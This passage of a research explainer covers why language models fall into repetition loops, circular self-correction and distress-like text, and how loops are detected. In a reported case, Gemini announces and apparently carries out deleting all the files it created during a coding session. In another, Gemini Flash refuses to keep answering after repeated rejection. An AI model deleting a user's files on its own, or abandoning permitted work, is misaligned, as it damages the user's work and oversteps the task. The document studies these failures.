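loss = −*p* · ln *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) · Σᵢ ln *qᵢ*

where *q*₀ is the student's probability for the easy step and *qᵢ* its probability for hard step *i*. Since the student can't use the context to choose, its best option is to match how often each step occurs overall. Proposition 3.1 in the study gives the result:

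*q*₀ = *p* and *qᵢ* = (1 − *p*)/*n*

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each hard step gets a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, while the easy, circular step keeps 0.3. The student still gives useful-looking steps a total probability of 70%, but the circular step is the most probable one, so greedy decoding always picks it. Three indistinguishable hard steps are enough to cause this, since each gets about 0.23. With two, each would get 0.35, and greedy decoding would pick one of them instead.

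Temperature changes the odds. If each step is a single token, the probability of circling at temperature *T* is

0.3^(1/*T*) / (0.3^(1/*T*) + 5 × 0.14^(1/*T*))

| Temperature | Chance of circling | Average number of circles before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0 | 100% | Never moves on |

The last column assumes that the probabilities stay the same on every return, though in a real loop they usually shift towards repetition.

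### A maze for testing the idea

To test this mechanism, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a kind of maze called a star graph. A start point leads to a junction, and five paths, each four steps long, lead out from it. The model receives a list of the connections, with shuffled labels, and has to write a route from the start to a given goal at the end of one path. In the training routes, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

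Every move is easy to learn except the one at the junction, where the model has to work out which path leads to the goal. With greedy decoding, an 85-million-parameter model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, although picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time.

When the paths were only two steps long, the same kind of model learned to choose correctly almost every time, and the loops disappeared. They returned when the model was smaller. In a version of the short maze with more possible labels, the 12-layer model never went back from the junction under greedy decoding, while a two-layer model did so about 10 times per route and a one-layer model about 53 times. This fits the finding that smaller open models loop more.

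Raising the temperature gets the model away from the junction but doesn't teach it which path to take. When the training routes also included wrong paths, the model's routes at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

### Making the same wrong turn again

The second mechanism doesn't require a hard step. Pipis and colleagues changed the training routes so that the teacher picked one of the five paths at random and followed it to the end. If the path was wrong, the teacher returned to the start and picked again. The student only had to learn to give each path a 20% probability.

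The model chose almost evenly among the paths but slightly favoured some, and it tended to favour the same ones each time it came back. Greedy decoding turned this small preference into a fixed choice. The model then took its most-used path about 12 times on average and reached the goal 44% of the time. At all the higher temperatures tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time.

The model's preference at the junction seems to be partly built into the weights, although the model may also be copying its earlier choice from the text. The researchers tested this by looking at its second choice, which greedy decoding doesn't take, so copying can't easily explain why it would persist. From one visit to the junction to the next, the top choice stayed the same 80% of the time and the second choice 60% of the time. Both figures would be about 20% if the ranking were random on each visit.

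The loops also disappeared when the training routes were slightly less likely to revisit a path. The model then reached the goal every time under greedy decoding without repeating a path.

The two mechanisms can combine. In a maze with ten paths, the teacher took the right one half the time and divided the rest equally among four wrong ones, giving each 12.5%. A student that can't identify the right path can still recognise a wrong one after trying it. It should then give that path 12.5% and spread the other 87.5% over the remaining nine, or about 9.7% each. The wrong path it just tried is now the most probable, so greedy decoding takes it again. The researchers propose that this is why the trained model reached the goal only 15% of the time.

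A padding error affected the maze models in the first version of the study. Pipis and colleagues retrained them, which changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions.

### Two contest problems

Two responses from OpenThinker3 1.5B with greedy decoding resemble these mechanisms. In one AIME problem, the letters A to L are randomly divided into six pairs, each pair is put in alphabetical order to make a word, and the six words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings. It then needed to deduce that the last word can contain G only if no pair has both its letters from H to L. Instead, it kept repeating that each word is its two letters in order, until it was writing little else.

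Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had both models continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check them for a key insight, which it found in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. This fits the first mechanism well, since the student was much less likely to produce the useful step.

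The other problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly found that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions. But after setting aside the last digit, it required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. This would make the last digit zero, which isn't allowed. The model recognised the contradiction and started again, but made essentially the same mistake five more times.

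At temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 continuations, while the student corrected it in 19. This gap is larger than the slight preferences behind the second mechanism, so the ten-path maze is probably a closer match.

The student eventually escaped the loop, made a different mistake and entered another loop, in which it kept checking the same sums, such as "7 + 6 + 4 = 17". When the researchers gave the teacher the text up to this point, it also got stuck in all five greedy continuations. The teacher may have a similar learning error, or the long, confused text may have caused it to loop, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

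Each move in the maze is a single token chosen from a few options, so the researchers know exactly which one is right. A step in a proof can take many forms, and nobody can list all the alternatives, so the study doesn't measure *p* and *n* for a real reasoning model. The maze experiments show that learning errors can cause loops, but they don't show what share of loops in real models these errors cause.

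Some wider evidence suggests that models return to failed ideas. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how many unsuccessful AIME 2025 responses repeatedly resumed from a point the model had already rejected. For R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, the share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with random sampling; for the 7B model, it was 52% and 38%. These figures cover only failed responses, so the rates over all responses could be much lower.

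### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

While Pipis and colleagues look for the origin of loops in training, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, study what changes inside the model when a loop begins. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to cause loops, with 100 of each of seven kinds: square roots, long division, Newton's method, the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, truth-teller puzzles and logical paradoxes. They instruct the model to write out every step.

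A repeating string of digits counts as a numerical loop if it is longer than 500 tokens, because no LoopBench problem requires more than 500 digits of precision. In a statement loop, the model repeats whole sentences. The table shows how often some of the models looped. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and Claude used its default settings.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
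|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B Base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | Reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

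Numerical loops occur in all three types of model. Duan and colleagues attribute them to calculations that really do produce repeating digits, such as a long row of zeros, which then fill the recent text and make further repetition more likely.

Statement loops are mostly a problem of reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues also found that some instruction-tuned models rarely looped, while their reasoning versions looped often. They suggest that reasoning examples contain more circular steps, such as restating and backtracking, that a model can resort to.

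### What happens just before a statement loop

Duan and colleagues compared 50 responses that looped with 50 that didn't. Just before a loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually common and received more of the model's attention. The researchers think the model had reached a dead end and kept starting new attempts, until these words took up too much of its attention.

They also sorted the sentences in looping responses into 200 groups according to their hidden states. The model began cycling through the same few groups while the wording was still changing, so it was repeating ideas before it repeated sentences. Software could use this pattern to detect loops early.

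Once the wording repeated exactly, the hidden states for the same word in successive copies became almost identical, and the entropy of the model's predictions fell close to zero. A simple classifier could distinguish looping from normal hidden states with more than 99% accuracy. Duan and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the model's internal state. But nearly identical text should produce nearly identical hidden states, so the collapse may be a result of the repetition rather than its cause.

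The surge in "But" and "Wait" is also only correlated with looping. A stuck model might write these words more often and also be more likely to loop, without the words causing the loop. Duan and colleagues did not test whether suppressing the extra attention would prevent looping.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) counts the tokens that began the first repeat in about 20,000 loops from an early version of the company's small language model LFM2.5-2.6B. The most common was " the", at 11.4%, followed by " So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and " But" (2.5%). Most loops therefore began with a token outside these five, although reflective words could still have been common in the text just before the repeat.

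Liquid AI calls these tokens "overtrained" and suggests that an uncertain model falls back on them. The counts alone don't establish this, because " the" is very common in any English text. A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of token matters. Liquid AI trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer other plausible tokens at the positions where loops had begun, and the model's loop rate fell from 22.9% to 1%.

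### How the two accounts compare

The two accounts mostly describe different stages of the same failure. Duan and colleagues find that a model stuck in its reasoning goes back over earlier steps. Pipis and colleagues explain why it might do so, since returning to familiar text is easier to learn than taking the next useful step. The model's growing confidence in the repeated text then sustains the loop.

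Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how often it looped, while Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less. LoopBench separates statement loops from numerical loops, which helps explain the difference. Statement loops become rarer with size in both the Qwen3 and R1-Distill-Qwen families, but numerical loops become more common with size in Qwen3, so combining the two hides the pattern. The example responses in Pipis and colleagues' AIME study are closer to statement loops, so the two findings may conflict very little.

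Duan and colleagues also found no link between looping and distillation, and point to a distilled 8B model that was unusually stable. But Pipis and colleagues compare student models with their own teachers, and don't claim that every distilled model loops a lot.

Decoding settings also affect how often models loop. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B looped in 37% of its AIME responses under greedy decoding, but Duan and colleagues, who used a higher temperature and a repetition penalty, report a rate of only about 7%, equivalent to two of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Loop rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

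Even large models may get stuck in loops. *Jais 3* (2026) describes extra training against loops for all six versions of an Arabic-centric model family, including the largest, which has 375 billion parameters.

More training on good examples is not always enough to stop a reasoning model from looping. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports how often a small reasoning model looped after each stage of training.

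| After this stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on examples | 14.98% |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

The last two stages directly targeted loops. The first always treated a looping response as the rejected one, and the second, reinforcement learning, penalized repetition early on. This may be why these stages reduced looping so much, while reinforcement learning made little difference to Phi-4's loop rate.

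The task also affects where loops occur. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) used examples of a reviewer's reasoning to train three models to review stories against 14 criteria. Of 4,007 failed responses, 3,551 contained a loop in the reasoning. About 96% of the loops occurred on three criteria, all of which involved listing things. When two models looped on the same story, they usually did so on the same criterion.

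Lists can cause loops even when a model's reasoning is turned off. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models to list things such as the 88 constellations. With thinking turned off, the small E2B model looped in seven of eight attempts. In one, it got most of the first 47 right, then wrote "Volans" for the other 41. When listing episodes of the television series *The Wire*, the 31B model looped in five of eight attempts with thinking on but in none with it off.

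### Loops and exhausted budgets

A model that loops while thinking can use up its token limit before it answers, but running out of tokens doesn't prove that it looped. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish persistent looping, in which a model repeats identical content, from excessive reflection, in which it keeps returning to the same issues in different words. A model may also run out of tokens while making progress on a plan that is too long for its limit.

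*"are" you chewing my tokens?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "are" about a thousand times while thinking. The user who reported it did not know how to reproduce the problem, so its cause remains unknown. Repeating a single word looks more like self-reinforcing repetition, possibly started by a serving fault, than a return to a failed argument.

Claude Fable 5.2 failed differently in November 2026, when Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes images in code. At the highest of five effort levels, it used 128,000 tokens on thinking and ran out before producing an image. It drew a good pelican at the second-highest level. The failed attempt would cost about $5.12 at the listed price of $40 per million output tokens.

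Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 failed in the same way. Sonnet's failed attempt cost $1.28, about 22 times as much as its successful drawing one level lower. Fable 5 and 5.1 both completed the drawing at the highest level.

Willison calls this a bug but doesn't report any repeated text, so these runs show only that the models reached their token limits. Finding out why would require reading the reasoning to see whether the models repeated sentences, returned to the same decisions in new words, or were still working towards a drawing. A higher token limit would be most likely to help in the last case.

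## Circular self-correction, self-criticism and drift

A model can recognise an error, announce a correction and then repeat the error, as OpenThinker3 did with its eight-digit numbers. The best-known case involves a much easier request, for the seahorse emoji. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a user on X posted ChatGPT's muddled attempts at it on 6 September 2025. People then tried other models, and many wrote that the emoji existed, produced the wrong one, retracted it and tried again.

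### An emoji that does not exist

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has never included a seahorse emoji, and the last serious proposal to add one failed in 2018. Many people are still sure they remember one. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) reports that a 1988 Toshiba word processor had a small seahorse among its built-in pictures, but few of those people can have used it.

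Theia Vogel, who published the most detailed analysis of the failure in 2025, asked four models 100 times each whether a seahorse emoji exists. The models answered yes 83% to 100% of the time. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes Vogel's suggestion that models may have picked up the mistake from people, and may also have generalised from the many other sea animals that do have emoji.

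A wrong "yes" is an ordinary factual error, but the model's behavior becomes strange when it tries to write the emoji. In one reply that SeahorseBench recorded, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max offered a horse, a seal, another horse, a tropical fish and an otter, and rejected each of them.

### Reading the middle layers

To see where the wrong emoji comes from, Vogel used the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens computes logits from the hidden state after an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last:

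logit of token *i* at layer *ℓ* = *wᵢ* · norm(*h*_ℓ)

Here *h*_ℓ is the hidden state after layer *ℓ*, norm is the model's final rescaling and *wᵢ* is the token's output embedding. Because layers only add to the hidden state, the state after a middle layer often already contains a rough version of the final prediction.

Vogel applied the lens to Llama 3.3 70B. According to *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), this showed the late layers building a combination that amounts to "seahorse plus emoji". The model would prepare to write a real emoji the same way. For a fish, it combines "fish" with "emoji", and the output table has a matching entry.

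An invented example shows what happens when there is no matching entry. Suppose the final hidden state is (1, 1.2, 2), where the numbers stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji".

| Token | Output embedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3.2 | 46% |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 37% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 17% |

A seahorse emoji with the embedding (1, 1, 1) would get a logit of 4.2 and the highest probability, 55%. Without it, softmax cannot produce an error message and divides all the probability among the tokens that exist, so the horse emoji gets the largest share.

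Real models often write an emoji as several byte tokens, which makes the trap slightly worse. The horse face and tropical fish emojis share their first three UTF-8 bytes and differ only in the fourth. A model can therefore commit to an animal emoji before it generates the byte that determines which animal.

Factual training can help with the seahorse emoji. A model that answers "yes, there is a seahorse emoji" has a fact wrong, and one that has learned the right fact can say no without needing the missing token. Spicker therefore overstates the case in concluding that the model's knowledge of the world is correct, that only its vocabulary is at fault, and that factual training would not help. A larger vocabulary wouldn't help, because no sequence of bytes encodes a seahorse emoji.

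nostalgebraist warned that the logit lens reveals only some of what is going on, since a hidden state can hold information that doesn't look like a prediction of any token. Anthropic's newer J-lens method is meant to do better. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. For the seahorse, though, the logit lens result fits well with the emoji that models write, which are mostly horses and sea animals.

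### Why the correction fails

Before the model writes the emoji, its hidden state represents what it is about to produce. Once the emoji is in the text, the model processes it as a horse, which the text has presented as a seahorse. In human writing, a correction often follows such a mistake, so "wait, that's a horse" becomes a likely continuation.

When the model corrects itself, it rejects the wrong animal but still assumes that a seahorse emoji exists. A phrase such as "the correct seahorse emoji is" leads it to build the same combination as before, which again has no match. In the example above, if the rejection lowers the horse's logit by 1, the fish leads with 3.0. This would explain why Qwen3 Max moved from one animal to another.

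In its reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b generated the same animal, the dolphin, over and over, often right after identifying it as a dolphin. The repeated text had probably begun to reinforce itself, which would outweigh any effect of the rejections.

Other models escape the loop. Kimi K2 tried a unicorn and then the horse face three times before writing that no official seahorse emoji exists. Each failed attempt makes this statement more plausible, because a missing emoji explains the failures better than bad luck does. Each attempt also makes another attempt more likely, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger in a given model.

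Vogel speculated that reinforcement learning helps because it trains a model on its own output, which gives the model a chance to learn what happens when it tries to write something it can't. Reinforcement learning is not enough by itself, since gpt-oss-20b also had it.

Reaching the right answer doesn't always end the loop. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse* collected replies from eight models to the request "Show me a seahorse emoji". Three correctly replied that there isn't one, and the other five treated it as real. One of those five produced a very long reply full of wrong animals, invented codes and mock announcements. Partway through, it wrote that the real seahorse emoji doesn't exist and offered a crab instead, but then kept searching.

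By then the reply had become a comedy routine, with headings such as "Final answer" and "Last try", and another failed attempt fit that style better than stopping. The eight replies don't show how often each model would fail. They also predate the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still fail.

### Working out one answer and writing another

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the term "answer thrashing" for a behavior that occurred during training, in which the model has the correct answer but keeps writing a different one. This differs from the seahorse case, where the model has no correct emoji to write.

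In the card's main example, the model was solving a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24. It reached 24 repeatedly, but each time it wrote 48 as the result, rejected that answer and started again. It finally gave 48. This happened because the training data mistakenly listed 48 as the correct answer, so reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for writing it.

The pattern arises because the working in the text raises the logit of "24" for the next token, while the rewarded habit raises the logit of "48". Suppose the working adds 3, the habit adds 4 and the two tokens are otherwise equal. The model then has a 73% chance of writing "48", and always writes it under greedy decoding. Checking the working again doesn't help, because the working was already right.

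A developer can remedy this kind of loop by correcting the answer key so that training stops rewarding the wrong number. The seahorse emoji loop can't be fixed this way because the emoji doesn't exist. A loop caused by a wrong answer key can also be a useful sign of bad training data, provided someone reads the reasoning.

Anthropic also looked inside the model during these episodes. In *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the card, Papirus says that features for panic, frustration and anxiety were active. Anthropic discusses these features under model welfare and covers other reasoning difficulties as well as answer thrashing.

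Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it, so once the model is writing exclamations about its own fingers, a "panic" feature could be active simply because the text sounds panicked.

### Gemini's "I am a disgrace"

Google's Gemini produced the most public examples of self-criticism. In June 2025, Duncan Haldane posted a screenshot of a failed coding session, which is transcribed in Cook's *Self-loathing AI* (2025). Gemini wrote that "the code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool", and that it would delete all the files it had created. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports that Gemini then deleted them, but the text in the screenshot includes only its statement that it would.

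A Reddit user described a worse session in July. Gemini first wrote that it was cautiously optimistic about fixing a bug. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025), it later called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and "all possible and impossible universes". It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

The list of disgraces and the 86 copies are two different failures. The items in the list keep changing, and each sets up a bigger one. The copies are an ordinary repetition loop, which the list was well suited to start because its items all open with the same words.

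On 7 August, Google's Logan Kilpatrick called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*) that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had already partly addressed it. Google gave no technical cause. "Looping" describes the 86 copies, but it doesn't explain why the text was self-critical.

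### Measuring distress in Gemma

Google's open Gemma models are easier to study. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested nine models from seven families by giving them tasks and rejecting every answer. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary questions. The conversations ran for three to eight turns.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4,000 responses per model for frustration, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete breakdown). Soligo and colleagues count a score of 5 or more as high. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the responses, and 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

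In the eight-turn puzzles, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a high score, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so repeated rejection has a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote long, self-critical apologies but, unlike Gemma, stayed coherent.

The researchers then asked whether this came from pretraining or from later training. Base models don't reliably answer in a chat format, so the researchers took the openings of 20 frustrated Gemma responses, had Claude reword them, and let base and instruction-tuned models continue them. When given openings that stopped after 20 tokens, before any emotional language, instruction-tuned Gemma continued with high frustration 6% of the time and base Gemma 2%. Instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo never did.

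The base models of all three families behaved much alike. On ordinary questions, with openings that ran up to the first emotional words, the base version of OLMo showed frustration most often (14%, against 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen). Later training reduced frustration in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. Google has not released the checkpoints or data from that stage, so outsiders can't tell which part of Gemma's later training caused the increase.

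### A fix with 280 examples

Reassurance in the prompt helped only partly. Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as success, lowered its average score in three-turn puzzles from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored high.

Soligo and colleagues used the calmest of these responses as training data, with the reassurance removed from the prompts. Fine-tuning on 650 of them did not reduce frustration. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, did. For a calm response *c* and a frustrated response *f* to the same prompt, the standard loss is

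loss = −ln *σ*( *β* · [ ln(*p*(*c*)/*p*₀(*c*)) − ln(*p*(*f*)/*p*₀(*f*)) ] )

where *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ is the probability under the original model, *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the model responds. At the start, *p* equals *p*₀ and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the calm response and halves that of the frustrated one, the bracket becomes ln 4. With *β* = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

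Ordinary fine-tuning only makes calm responses more likely, while DPO also makes frustrated ones less likely, which may be why DPO worked. After one pass through 280 preference pairs, all based on number puzzles, the average share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to ordinary questions, and scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not fall.

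A reply can have a low frustration score and still contain self-criticism, as some of the "calm" training examples do. One preferred response, with a score of 0, includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The pairs therefore taught Gemma to avoid despair more than to stop apologising.

The fix also prevents breakdowns better than it ends them. The researchers took responses that had scored 7 or more, cut them 200 tokens before the end, reworded them and had the repaired model continue. It still wrote high-frustration text 38% of the time, about as often as base Gemma. None of the models recovered consistently. Removing such text from the conversation is probably better than asking the model to calm down.

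### When two copies of a model talk to each other

In these cases, the continued pressure comes from a user or a failed task, but two copies of a model can also drift far without any pressure. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes open-ended conversations in which both speakers were Claude. In 90–100% of them, the two copies soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness. They then moved on to profuse thanks and later to spiritual or poetic language.

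When copies of Opus 4 talked to each other, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity by the thirtieth turn, and many ended in Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that conversations tend towards from many starting points.

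The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that a small bias could produce this result by compounding. Let *x* be how spiritual a reply is, on a scale where 0 is ordinary conversation. Each reply keeps a fraction *r* of the tone of the previous one and adds a small bias *b*:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* · *x*ₙ + *b*

The next table uses an invented bias of 0.02. In the first case, both speakers follow each other's tone almost completely. In the second, something like a practical question pulls the conversation halfway back each time.

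| Replies | *r* = 0.98 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The tone levels off at *b*/(1 − *r*), which is 1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. A bias too small to notice in any one reply can therefore dominate a long conversation if nobody changes the subject. The two speakers' biases must also be in the same direction, as they are when both speakers are copies of one model. If one added 0.02 and the other subtracted it, the effects would mostly cancel.

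This fits another Anthropic finding, that only about 13% of conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns when the model was given a particular task or role. A task gives the model a direction that the open-ended conversations lacked.

The argument explains why the drift goes so far but not why it goes in that direction. The bias could come from training the model to be warm, curious and agreeable, or from the many human texts in which AIs discuss their own minds. A developer could test these explanations separately by changing one part of the training and rerunning the conversations. The final strings of emoji are easier to explain, because short repeated messages can sustain themselves like any other loop.

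### Imitation or an internal state?

All this behaviour may come from imitating human text. People have written a great deal about failing, apologising and giving up, and a model that has begun such a passage is likely to continue it. The similar results for the three base models support this, since those models had learned mainly by predicting text. Goodfire's *Stories in Space* reports that a model's activations follow the changing emotional tone of a story, so a model can represent sadness because a character is sad.

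Imitation of human text in general can't explain why later training increased expressions of frustration in Gemma but reduced them in Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's could still come from a narrower kind of imitation, if Google's training happened to favour an assistant character that takes failure badly.

The other reading is that repeated failure puts the model in a functional internal state, a pattern of activity that plays some of the roles of an emotion. The state lasts for a while and changes what the model does next. Calling it functional doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

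Soligo and colleagues looked for such a state with a version of the logit lens. They collected 1,200 tokens for six basic emotions and measured how far the middle layers raised the logits of each emotion's tokens above their usual level. In frustrated conversations, the scores for every emotion except joy rose, and they were already high 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional words. So the activity isn't just a reaction to emotional words the model has already written.

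The DPO-trained model had much lower scores on the same text, peaking at about 0.5 standard deviations above normal instead of 1.5. Training only layers 30 to 35 reduced frustration nearly as much as training all the layers, while training only the last 20 did little. If DPO had only taught Gemma to hide its frustration at the last moment, training the final layers should have been enough.

This is good evidence that something in the middle layers drives the distressed text. It doesn't rule out imitation, because the lens measures how strongly the model favors emotional words. A model about to write a despairing character would have to favor those words before producing the first one, and training it not to write such a character would weaken that preference.

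Effects on behaviour other than word choice would be stronger evidence. Gemini Flash once refused to continue after repeated rejection, writing that it would not respond to messages like "Wrong" or "Incorrect". That is suggestive, but the model may have been imitating frustrated characters in stories. According to Papirus, Opus 4.6 said in a pre-deployment interview that conflicts like answer thrashing were perhaps the most plausible candidate for negative experience in a system like itself. This adds little evidence, because the model also learned to talk about itself from human text.

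The two readings are compatible, since a model could learn a state by imitating people and then use it to guide its own actions. To test this directly, researchers could raise or lower the activity in the middle layers while keeping the text the same, then measure whether the model gives up sooner or deletes more files. Such interventions have changed the emotions models express in writing, but Soligo and colleagues note that evidence for effects on wider behaviour is still lacking.

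## Detecting and stopping loops in use

A loop can run until the model reaches its token limit, so the operator needs to catch it early. The simplest way is to count repeated token sequences. Pipis and colleagues label a finished response as a loop if the same 30-token sequence occurs at least 20 times, and software can apply the same rule while the model is still generating text.

If the repeating passage is *P* tokens long, the rule triggers after

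tokens written = 19*P* + 30

The first copy of the sequence takes 30 tokens, and each of the other 19 ends *P* tokens after the one before it. The study's looser rule, a 10-token sequence occurring 10 times, triggers after 9*P* + 10 tokens.

| Repeating passage | Length in tokens | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1 | 49 | 19 |
| A sentence | 12 | 258 | 118 |
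| A paragraph | 400 | 7,630 | 3,610 |
| A long argument | 1,600 | 30,430 | 14,410 |

These figures count overlapping copies, since 30 tokens cover two and a half copies of a 12-token sentence. The strict rule is slow to detect long repeated passages, and a repeated 1,600-token argument could never trigger it within the study's limit of 30,000 tokens. The looser rule is faster but gave many false alarms. A developer could instead require fewer copies of longer passages. Three exact copies of a 400-token paragraph take only 1,200 tokens and are hard to explain as normal writing.

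Tables and code cause false alarms because they repeat text for good reason. The source code of Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B (2026), the page that documents the model, contains the same line of styling code in well over a hundred table cells. That line is probably more than 30 tokens long, so a model that wrote this page would trigger the rule. However, the numbers between the copies change from cell to cell, while in a true loop everything between the copies is the same too. Checking for this difference would prevent many false alarms, but not all. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats "142857" forever, so a correct answer to 500 places looks exactly like a loop.

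Paraphrased loops have the opposite problem of repeating too little exact text. In *[BUG]The browser subagent has been getting stuck in an infinite reasoning loop*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, posted the reasoning of an agent that had to click a "send" button. Nine times, the agent decided to click, noted the button's label, wrote "Wait" and raised another consideration, such as a different way to select the button, a short delay before clicking or a screenshot afterwards. A person can see the loop, but hardly any 30-token sequence occurs twice.

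### Warning signs before the text repeats

Duan and colleagues try to detect such circling from the model's hidden states, before the wording starts to repeat. Their detector covers only statement loops, because repeated digits are often part of a correct calculation.

The detector averages the last layer's hidden states over each sentence *i* to get *hᵢ*. A linear classifier, which learned to tell looping text from normal text, then gives the sentence a score:

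*xᵢ* = *w* · *hᵢ* + *b*

A score above zero suggests a loop. One sentence can score high by chance, so the detector adds up the evidence with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *r*)

Here *r* is the average score in responses without loops. The total *S* rises when a sentence scores above *r* and falls when one scores below it, but it never drops below zero. The detector raises an alarm only if *S* stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. In this invented example, *r* is −1, the threshold is 3 and *S* must stay above it for two sentences.

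| Sentence | Score *x* | Total *S* | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 3 | −2 | 1.5 | No |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | No |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Yes |

The isolated high score in sentence 2 has no effect, but three fairly high scores in a row set off the alarm.

Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight reasoning models, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal responses for each. The table shows the results for five of these models, including results when a single sentence above the threshold was enough to flag a loop.

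| Model | Loops caught early | False alarms | Average warning, in tokens | Caught, single sentence | False alarms, single sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 | 82% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 | 78% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 | 72% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 32% | 1,751 | 82% | 48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 | 84% | 62% |

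Across all eight models, the detector caught 64–76% of loops and gave false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses. Its warnings came about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat, early enough to intervene.

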